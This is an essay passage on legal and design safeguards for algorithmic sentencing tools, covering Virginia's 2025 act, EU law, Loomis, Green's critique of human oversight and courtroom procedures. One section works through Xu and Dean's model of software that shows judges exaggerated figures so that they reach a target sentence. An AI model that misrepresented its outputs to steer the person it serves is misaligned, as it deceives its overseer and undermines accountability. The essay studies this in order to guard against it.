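Cliff Hayes, the Virginia delegate who introduced a 2025 bill on AI in criminal justice, said he wanted to prevent over-reliance on the tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) originally required a qualified person to record why they had accepted, changed or rejected a tool's recommendation. A Senate committee removed that requirement in February. Governor Glenn Youngkin then returned the bill with a recommendation on human oversight, as The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) reports, and the wording changed again before the bill became law.

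| Version of the bill | What it required at sentencing |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | A qualified person reviews and approves the tool's output before anyone uses it, and records the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it |
| February 2025 | The judge makes the decision, and does not make it "solely on the basis of" the tool's recommendation |
| Final act, April 2025 | The judge makes the decision, and nobody makes it "without the involvement of a human decision-maker" |

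The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025) is the final act, in force since 1 July 2025. Its last change, which is easy to miss, concerns the difference between deciding solely on the basis of the software's recommendation and being involved in the decision. A judge who copies the software's figure has done both.

The act also makes any use of a tool's recommendation subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law". This gives the carer's lawyer no new ground for an objection, because some other law has to permit it. But the definition of a tool in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) is broad. It covers any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions, so it would include a simple guideline calculator as well as a chatbot.

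The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 law on the use of personal data in criminal justice, is closer to Virginia's February version. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. However, a member state can authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 alone would therefore let a country automate sentences, as long as offenders could ask for a person to intervene. Other law, such as the right to a fair trial, might well prevent this.

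### Reserving the final decision for a human

Other rules require a human to make the final decision. A 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges and makes the judge responsible for the decision. The opinion is judicial policy, not a statute.

*Recital 61* of the European Union's AI Act (2024) allows AI to support judges, but says the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals form the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. No article of the Act expressly forbids a court from letting software choose a sentence.

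The Act's binding duties apply mainly to systems that the European Union (2024) classes as high-risk, including those that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. In the European Commission's examples, software that drafts judgments or suggests a decision from the outcomes of similar past cases is high-risk, but a database that lets judges search by keyword or area of law is not.

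The Commission's examples don't mention sentencing. A program like the Malaysian one would presumably be high-risk, because it takes the facts of a case and proposes an outcome based on earlier cases. A sentencing information system that a judge searches by type of offence probably would not be. A guideline calculator may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The carer could get 14 months from a high-risk program or from one that isn't, but would have the Act's protections only in the first case.

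Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must make it possible for users to understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias and override the output. Courts must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it. But these duties won't apply until 2 December 2027. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision made compliance harder than expected. The Act does not oblige any court to adopt AI, as Entcheva and Mazilescu (2024) point out.

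Several other bodies want judges to keep the final decision, including India's Supreme Court in its 2026 draft rules. In December 2025, UNESCO published guidelines for courts that call for human oversight and human decision-making. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has argued that people should have access to a human judge. This is narrower than the general right to a human decision that Huq doubts, because it applies only to courts, where the case for such a right is stronger. UNESCO's guidelines and Satterthwaite's reports can influence governments, but they don't bind judges.

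### Requiring reasons and a chance to object

*Loomis* requires more of judges than most of these newer rules do. A Wisconsin judge who considers a COMPAS score has to identify other factors that support the sentence, and the offender can appeal if the judge doesn't. Abrahamson's proposal would also require an explanation of the tool itself.

Virginia's original bill would instead have required judges to explain their response to the tool, whether they accepted or rejected its recommendation. Unlike under a presumptive recommendation, agreeing would have saved the judge little time, although the judge could still have pasted the same explanation into every file.

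The AI Act will give people affected by a high-risk system a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But a judge could describe both accurately without having formed a view about whether the sentence was right.

### Would these rules catch Judge Joe?

In Taylor's example, Judge Joe always imposes the sentence the software recommends. Suppose he gives the carer 14 months because the program returned 14.

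| Rule | Would it catch Joe? |
|---|---|
| Virginia's 2025 act | Probably not, because Joe is involved and signs the order |
| Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive | Perhaps, if a court looks at how he decided |
| China's 2022 opinion | In principle, but it would be hard to prove |
| *Loomis*, if it applied to proposed sentences | Only if he gave no other reasons or admitted that the program decided |
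| Virginia's original bill | Perhaps, if someone compared his recorded reasons across many cases |
| The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Probably not, though they could catch a court that gave him no training |

The word "solely" could cover more than it first appears to. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency whose scores banks used in deciding whether to lend. The agency argued that it had made no decision, because the bank made the final one. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned the EU's general data protection law, but Article 11 uses very similar words. If courts read them in the same way, a sentence that came from ProTRACTOR would be in breach even if Joe signed it. Courts would then have to decide how strongly a judge may draw on a recommendation, and a judge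 who moved most of the way towards 14 months might be in breach too.

The rules that reserve the decision for a judge seem to prohibit Joe's conduct more directly, since he let the program decide. But Joe did everything a judge normally does to make a decision. He read out the sentence, signed the order and accepted responsibility for it. A rule that holds him responsible may mostly ensure he takes the blame for the program's mistakes, as the operators in Elish's examples did.

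Joe would violate *Loomis* if he told the carer that he was imposing 14 months because the software said so. If he followed the software but cited the breach of trust, the earlier conviction and the repayment instead, his reasons would be true and relevant, and they could support 14 months. They could also support 9 or 18, but an appeal court that asks only whether the reasons support the sentence would have no ground to intervene.

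All these rules are easier to apply to a single decision than to a habit. The carer's file would not show that Joe had also followed the program in his last 200 cases. Even if the carer's lawyer obtained those files, Joe's agreement with the program would not alone prove that he had deferred to it.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). The weakest policies restrict decisions made solely by machines. Others require that people keep the discretion to override the software, and the most demanding call for meaningful human involvement.

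Green thinks all of these policies assume that people can notice when an algorithm is wrong or biased and correct it. He concludes that most of the research shows people failing at this. They may accept bad advice, or reject good advice and make the result worse.

He then argues that unreliable oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. Officials adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise have questioned, expecting a human to catch its mistakes. When the human misses one, the agency and the company can blame that person.

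In *Loomis*, the court knew that COMPAS's method was secret, that nobody had tested it on Wisconsin's population and that its developers had not intended it for sentencing. Any of these might have been a reason to keep the scores out of sentencing until the problem was fixed. Instead, the court required warnings about these problems and left each trial judge to allow for them.

Green's first claim is less well supported for judges than for officials in general. The judges in Dane County and Virginia did not simply approve their tools' output, but they did not reliably correct it either. This evidence supports Green's doubt that a human check makes a tool safe, though it doesn't show that judges will always defer to the tool.

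Green would still allow both human judgment and algorithms, but he proposes that institutions take on much of the oversight that current rules leave to the person using the algorithm. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the agency would have to publish its justification, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed it and a democratic process had approved it. A tool that violates rights or doesn't suit the decision would fail at the first stage, whatever oversight the agency promised.

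This approach could catch Joe before he sentenced anyone. Before introducing ProTRACTOR, a court would have to test how judges used it. If the test showed that judges accepted its figure even when someone had entered the wrong conviction, the court could not adopt it on the promise that judges would check.

In sentencing, it is hard to meet the requirement to show that the tool improves decisions. A court has no record of whether a 14-month sentence was just, so it would need to settle some of the disagreements about punishment that Ryberg describes. It could more easily show whether judges notice factual errors, or whether offenders understand the recommendation well enough to dispute it.

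None of the rules for courts described here requires both of Green's stages. The AI Act comes closest to requiring the first. Before a public body uses a high-risk system, it must assess the risks to fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee the system. But it doesn't have to prove this oversight works, and no public vote or hearing has to follow. Canada requires federal agencies to publish an impact assessment before they automate decisions, but that rule doesn't cover criminal courts.

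Pennsylvania partly carried out the second stage by holding public hearings on its risk tool, but its sentencing commission didn't establish in advance that judges would use the final version.

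## How can a recommendation be designed so that the judge still decides?

Pennsylvania's judges ignored a tool that gave them too little information, while the German lawyers who threw dice let a meaningless number change their sentences. A court that wants useful software has to avoid both results, and requiring the judge to decide is not enough. What the judge sees, when the judge sees it and who else can see it probably matter more.

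### Manipulator, master and mentor

Donohue, in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (2019), describes three roles that a machine can play at sentencing: manipulator, master and mentor.

Donohue's example of a master, a system that judges had to obey, is the federal sentencing guidelines in the years when they were binding. In 1986 the Sentencing Commission set up two drafting committees. The "Just Deserts" committee, under the law professor Paul Robinson, tried to put a number on every harm a crime could cause. Its draft encouraged judges to use a calculator to find the fourth root of the property damage, so damage of $160,000 would count only twice as much as damage of $10,000 (the fourth roots are 20 and 10). The "Crime Control" committee, under the economist Michael Block, tried to build a system around deterrence and incapacitation but never produced a workable draft. The Commission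 adopted something simpler than Robinson's scheme that drew more on past sentences. Donohue thinks judges minded losing their discretion more than any inaccuracy, and he expects them to object to any binding program for the same reason, however sophisticated it is.

Donohue uses risk scores as his example of a manipulator. A judge who starts from a guideline range may stay too close to it, which he calls starting-point anchoring. A risk score can instead draw the judge towards one aim of punishment at the expense of the others, which he calls philosophy anchoring. In the carer's case, a judge who starts from a sentence of 14 months can still consider every aim, but one who starts from a risk score of 7 out of 10 has begun by asking whether the carer is dangerous.

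Donohue considers philosophy anchoring the greater danger, partly because he expects judges to be reluctant to override a sophisticated program that returns a single answer. The distinction is useful, but judges in Pennsylvania and Virginia seemed to have little trouble setting their tools aside. The effect also doesn't depend on machine learning, contrary to his suggestion, since Virginia's hand-calculated score also measured only risk. The experiment with richer and poorer defendants better supports his worry, because a risk assessment reversed which defendant judges were more likely to imprison.

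A mentor gives the judge information, or asks questions, and leaves the reasoning to the judge.

### Sentencing information systems

The oldest design that leaves the decision to the judge is the sentencing information system. Donohue repeats a Scottish example in which a judge has to sentence a young man who robbed a shop with a knife and hurt nobody. The judge can look up robberies with knives, robberies of shops or robberies by young men, and each search may show a different spread of sentences. To use the system, the judge has to decide which earlier cases are like this one.

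Canadian researchers built some of the first systems in the 1980s. John Hogarth developed one in British Columbia, and Anthony Doob and Norman Park developed others for several provinces. Judges made little use of them, and the projects had ended by the early 1990s. Doob thought this was because trial judges weren't very interested in what other trial judges did. They looked to the appeal courts to learn what a sentence should be, and they couldn't learn that from an average.

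New South Wales had more success. The state created its Judicial Commission in 1986, and in the late 1980s the commission introduced a system that it still runs. The system shows judges graphs of past sentences alongside the legislation, appeal judgments and commentary that they need anyway, which may be one reason it survived. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), the High Court of Australia warned that past sentences can establish what range courts have used, but not that the range is correct.

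In Scotland, Cyrus Tata, Neil Hutton and Alan Paterson developed a system with the judges of the High Court of Justiciary, the country's highest criminal court, from 1993. Much of the work went into finding a better way to classify cases than by the legal name of the crime. *Assessing Methodological Approaches to Sentencing Data Analysis* (Gormley et al., 2022) also discusses this problem. According to the university record for *Beyond the Technology of Quick Fixes* (2003), an article on the Scottish experience, the system influenced judges' decisions, though this seems to be the university's own assessment. The courts later let it fall into disuse.

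Scotland has since turned to guidelines. An advisory body set up in October 2015 has preparing them among its duties, according to the Scottish Sentencing Council's *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland*. Poor data would still hinder a new database. The Scottish Sentencing and Penal Policy Commission's *Justice That Works* describes the country's justice data as fragmented, outdated and often on paper.

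American courts have adopted few such systems. Donohue gives two main reasons: judges and their staff have to enter much of the data, and critics doubt that the entries are representative. If a magistrate hears 1,500 cases a year and spends five minutes recording each one, the work takes 125 hours, and nearly all of the benefit goes to other magistrates in later cases. The magistrate will therefore be tempted to record only the unusual cases, which makes the entries unrepresentative.

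Donohue proposed that software should read the transcripts and extract the facts and the judge's reasons. This was ambitious in 2019, but language models can now do much of it, and Taiwan already uses AI to extract circumstances from judgments. Automatic extraction would save the magistrate's 125 hours, but it would also repeat the input problem in every case in the database. If the software regularly missed unpaid wages, a judge who searched for them would find nothing, and might conclude that no court had thought they mattered.

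Donohue also imagined an assistant that would talk to the judge. It could point out an unusual feature of a case, or warn judges that they were departing from their own past practice or regularly differed from their colleagues. He admits that a bad version would be as annoying as Clippy, Microsoft's animated paper clip, or would amount to improper private advice that the parties never hear. Judges might also start to treat the warnings as corrections. A judge who has always been too severe, for example, would be warned about departing from her past practice only when she tried to be lenient.

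### Supplementing the judge

Mathis Schwarze and Julian Roberts argue that, because of the input problem, software should add to the judge's reasoning and leave the sentence to the judge. They call this "supplementing not supplanting" the judge in their chapter of *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Ryberg and Roberts.

This is a sensible aim, but software can add to a judge's reasoning only if the judge has already done some. If the judge in the carer's case sees "14 months" before forming any view, and then takes off a month for the apology, the judge has supplemented the software. The statute might describe both arrangements in the same words.

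Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, helps to explain how the roles get reversed. In the same collection, John Zerilli's chapter *Algorithmic sentencing* (2021) draws on this research to discuss automation bias and automation complacency. Complacency means that people stop watching a machine closely because it usually works.

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to perform three flight-simulation tasks at once, one of which was automated. The volunteers missed far more of the automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Volunteers who only had to monitor the system detected its failures well in both conditions. So the risk of missing a system's errors depends on workload as well as on the system. A magistrate with forty theft cases in a day may check recommendations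 less carefully than a judge with one manslaughter case.

Pilots also find out when the automation fails, because the aircraft does something wrong. A judge who accepts 14 months when 9 would have been just will probably never find out about the mistake. So besides training to stay alert, judges need a task that makes them think about the case whether or not they suspect a mistake.

Judges also need practice at deciding without the software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, studied staff who screened calls about child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary adds that people can avoid following wrong scores more easily if they have experience of deciding without the tool.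 Today's judges have that experience, but judges who start their careers with the software will get it only if courts make them sentence some cases without it.

### Six design choices

None of the main proposals for protecting the judge's role seems to have been properly tested in a sentencing court. The closest evidence on each proposal varies a good deal.

| Design choice | Evidence from judges | Evidence from elsewhere |
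|---|---|---|
| The judge records a provisional sentence before seeing the output | Apparently none | Experiments with radiologists and the public |
| A range or a spread of past cases replaces the single figure | Mistaken ranges change real sentences, but no trial compares a range with a figure | Little that applies to sentencing |
| The judge gives reasons for following as well as for departing | Apparently none | A related experiment with students |
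| The defence sees the output in time to contest it | Malaysian courts have tried it without measuring the effect | Apparently none |
| A public body controls the model | American commissions do this, but nobody has isolated its effect on judges | Apparently none |
| Officials audit departures | American judges departed less under closer scrutiny | Not directly comparable |

**A provisional sentence first.** If the judge has to write down "9 months" and a short reason before the software shows anything, the program's figure cannot influence the judge's first reading of the case. The court can also measure the program's influence directly:

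pull = (final sentence − provisional sentence) / (program's figure − provisional sentence)

If the carer's judge writes 9, sees 14 and imposes 10, the pull is 1/5, or 0.2.

The experiments are fairly encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI advice on swapping ingredients in meals. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice, including one that made them answer before seeing it, reduced their reliance on bad advice. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and judges may not like them either.

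However, judges who must record a provisional sentence before seeing the software's recommendation may cling to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. A judge who is far too harsh might therefore learn less from the software under this design. Busy or lazy judges could also enter any number to get to the next screen.

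**The program can give a range or a spread of cases** instead of a single figure, which suggests there is one right answer and the program has found it. A range leaves the judge more room, but it still influences the sentence. Saul Molina-Martinez's judge chose the bottom of a miscalculated range, seven months above the bottom of the correct one.

A graph of individual past cases is better than a range, because it shows how many courts chose each sentence. Suppose 40 carers committed similar thefts, and courts gave 16 of them community sentences and sent the other 24 to prison for an average of 15 months. If a community sentence counts as zero, the average is 9 months in prison, although perhaps none of the 40 got 9 months. The average hides that the courts mainly disagreed about whether to send carers to prison at all.

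The spread becomes less reliable as the judge narrows the search, because fewer cases match. The database may hold 600 thefts from employers, but only 40 by carers and none by carers who had gone unpaid. A judge can also try several searches and keep the one that supports the sentence she already preferred, so the system should save every search. If courts have generally punished carers too severely, Ryberg's objection to making sentences more uniform applies to the graph too.

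Judges could be required to give reasons for following a recommendation as well as for departing from it, so that agreeing with the software no longer saves them work. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students flying a simulated aircraft made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The effect on judges might be smaller because they are already accountable to appeal courts. Writing reasons also takes time, and judges who have to write hundreds of explanations will soon reuse a standard paragraph.

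**Disclosure to the defence.** The carer's lawyer is most likely to notice a mistake, because she knows the facts and has a reason to look for one. To find it, she needs the entries, the formula or the comparison cases, and enough time to study them. In the first Malaysian hearing, Moinol's lawyer had the program's figure but no way to examine it.

Disclosure can also influence the defence lawyer. In *The Last Word in Court* (2005), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that lawyers playing the defence role asked for longer sentences when the prosecutor had demanded more. A defence lawyer who would have asked for a community sentence might ask for 8 months after seeing a recommendation of 14. So both sides should see the data entered into the program early, to correct it, but propose their own sentences before anyone sees the output. The drawback is that defendants would have to plead without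 the forecast that Moinol received.

**Public control.** In *Justice by Algorithm*, Isaac Taylor applies his principle of public control to advisory programs as well as binding ones, because he thinks both can undermine condemnation. In practice, a public body would choose the categories, publish the model and approve every update.

Pennsylvania judges found the state's tool unhelpful partly because public pressure had led the commission to remove the most contested content, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's account of interviews with them. The public may still have been right to object, since a more informative risk score could have done more harm. But if a public process removes everything anyone objects to, what remains may not help the judge.

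Officials can audit departures from the recommendations to find patterns that aren't visible in a single case, such as judges in Kentucky rejecting lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. But if officials audit only departures, judges can avoid scrutiny by following the recommendation. When Congress tightened appeals under the federal guidelines in 2003, it also provided for reports to Congress on judges who sentenced below the range. Few judges would want to appear in such a report, though we can't tell how much the reports contributed to the fall in departures that followed.

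An audit should therefore also sample cases where the judge agreed with the recommendation. Airport scanners sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a real bag's X-ray to test whether the operator notices. A court could similarly mix false recommendations into practice files to find out which judges accept them, but it should not use false recommendations in real cases.

### Steering a judge who is free to refuse

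In the designs discussed so far, the software shows the judge its actual output. A designer who cared only about the final sentence might alter that output to influence the judge. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, ask how far an algorithm could control a person's decisions through its recommendations alone. Their work is mathematical, and they did not test it on judges.

The idea is easiest to see in the carer's case. Suppose that the judge would impose 9 months without software and moves a third of the way towards whatever it recommends:

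final sentence = 9 + ⅓ × (recommendation − 9)

If a judge would have imposed 9 months and moves a third of the way toward the software's recommendation, an honest recommendation of 14 produces a sentence of about 10.7 months. If the company that runs the software wants the carer to get 14, it can show the judge 24, since 9 + ⅓ × 15 = 14. The judge may still feel independent, having imposed ten months less than the software recommended. The company would have to show 8 to a harsher judge, who would have imposed 17, to get the same 14 months.

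Xu and Dean use a curve instead of a straight line, because people tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are. In one of their examples, a loan manager who sees a probability n that a customer will repay acts as if it were

√n / (√n + √(1 − n))

If the true probability is 0.8, the manager acts as if it were 0.67. To make him act on 0.8, the algorithm has to show him 0.94.

To do this, the algorithm needs an estimate of how the judge reacts to its recommendations. Xu and Dean prove that, under fairly general assumptions, it can learn this from past decisions, even if all its earlier recommendations were honest. It mainly needs cases that looked the same to the judge but received different recommendations. If the software recommended 12 months for one thief and 18 for a similar one, and the judge gave them 10 and 12, then a 6-month difference in the recommendations changed the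 sentence by 2 months. The pull is therefore a third, which implies that the judge would have given both thieves 9 months without the software.

This control has limits. If the carer's judge would never impose more than 12 months for such a theft, no recommendation will produce a 14-month sentence. A judge who discovers the trick can also correct for it. The algorithm would then have to exaggerate more, the judge would discount more, and eventually the figures would carry hardly any information. Xu and Dean show that when both sides respond strategically, the recommendation can credibly indicate only a broad band containing the answer. If the algorithm's objective is very different from the judge's, it may give the same recommendation in every case.

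They assume that the algorithm can identify the ideal decision and has all the information the judge has. Neither assumption holds in sentencing, where people disagree about the ideal sentence and the judge may have heard an apology that isn't in the program's data. Even without knowing the ideal sentence, a company could steer a judge toward one that it or its client prefers.

The same method could serve a good purpose. Xu and Dean describe a judge who is more lenient towards women when deciding on release before trial. On a scale where higher is better for the defendant, the algorithm shows the judge 0.64 for a man and 0.27 for a woman so that the judge will settle on 0.4 for both. The judge has not knowingly chosen this equal result and could not honestly explain it. If a result goes wrong, the judge takes the blame and nobody examines the designer's aims, which Xu and Dean call "accountability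 laundering".

Some of these choices make it harder for a designer to steer judges. If a public body publishes the model, anyone can check that the same entries produce the same output for every judge. The program should not receive the judge's name. The provisional sentences create a new danger, however, because a designer could compare them with the final sentences to see how far the recommendation moves each judge. The court should keep the provisional sentences private, and the program should never receive one before it produces its output.

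These precautions would not stop a designer from steering the judge with true information. The designer could list the severe cases first or put the earlier conviction in large type. Even if the designer doesn't intend to steer the judge, decisions that people and machines make together can, as Solove and Matsumi warn, shift towards what the machine measures and neglect the moral issues.

### The carer's hearing

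A court that adopted these precautions might sentence the carer in this order.

1. A clerk enters the undisputed facts, which are the theft of 8,000, the repayment of 4,000, the earlier conviction and the guilty plea. Both lawyers receive the entries, together with the published model. The carer's lawyer points out that there is nowhere to enter the unpaid wages.
2. At the hearing, each lawyer proposes a sentence and the carer speaks. Nobody in the room has seen the program's output.
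3. The judge decides the disputed facts. She finds that the carer betrayed the employer's trust, that the apology was sincere, and that the wages had stopped three months before the first withdrawal.
4. She records a provisional sentence of 9 months, with two or three sentences of explanation.
5. The program runs on the clerk's entries and the judge's findings. The judge and both lawyers see the result together: a graph of past sentences for similar thefts, from 10 to 18 months, with the program's 14 marked on it if the court uses a single figure at all. Beside the graph is a list of the facts that the program left out, with the unpaid wages at the top.
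6. The lawyers respond, after an adjournment if they need one. The judge then passes sentence.

This would take too long for a ticketless traveller, but it isn't excessive for someone who may go to prison.

The written reasons should give the judge's findings, her aims in sentencing, the provisional sentence, what the program showed, and why she did or did not change her mind. If she stays at 9 months, she might explain that the past cases involved carers whose employers had paid them, and that three months without wages made this theft less blameworthy. The prosecutor can dispute that reasoning on appeal.

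If the judge moves from 9 months to 14, she has to give a reason for the extra five months other than the program's recommendation. She might say that the earlier cases persuaded her she had given too little weight to how heavily the employer depended on the carer. A simple check is to delete every mention of the program from her reasons and see whether they still explain why the carer deserves 14 months rather than 9.

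Judge Joe could complete all six steps too. He could type in a provisional sentence without thinking about it, wait for the program's figure and write some plausible reasons for adopting it. But his record would show a pull of exactly 1 in case after case, whether the program's figure was higher or lower than his own, and the auditors would have good reason to ask him about it.
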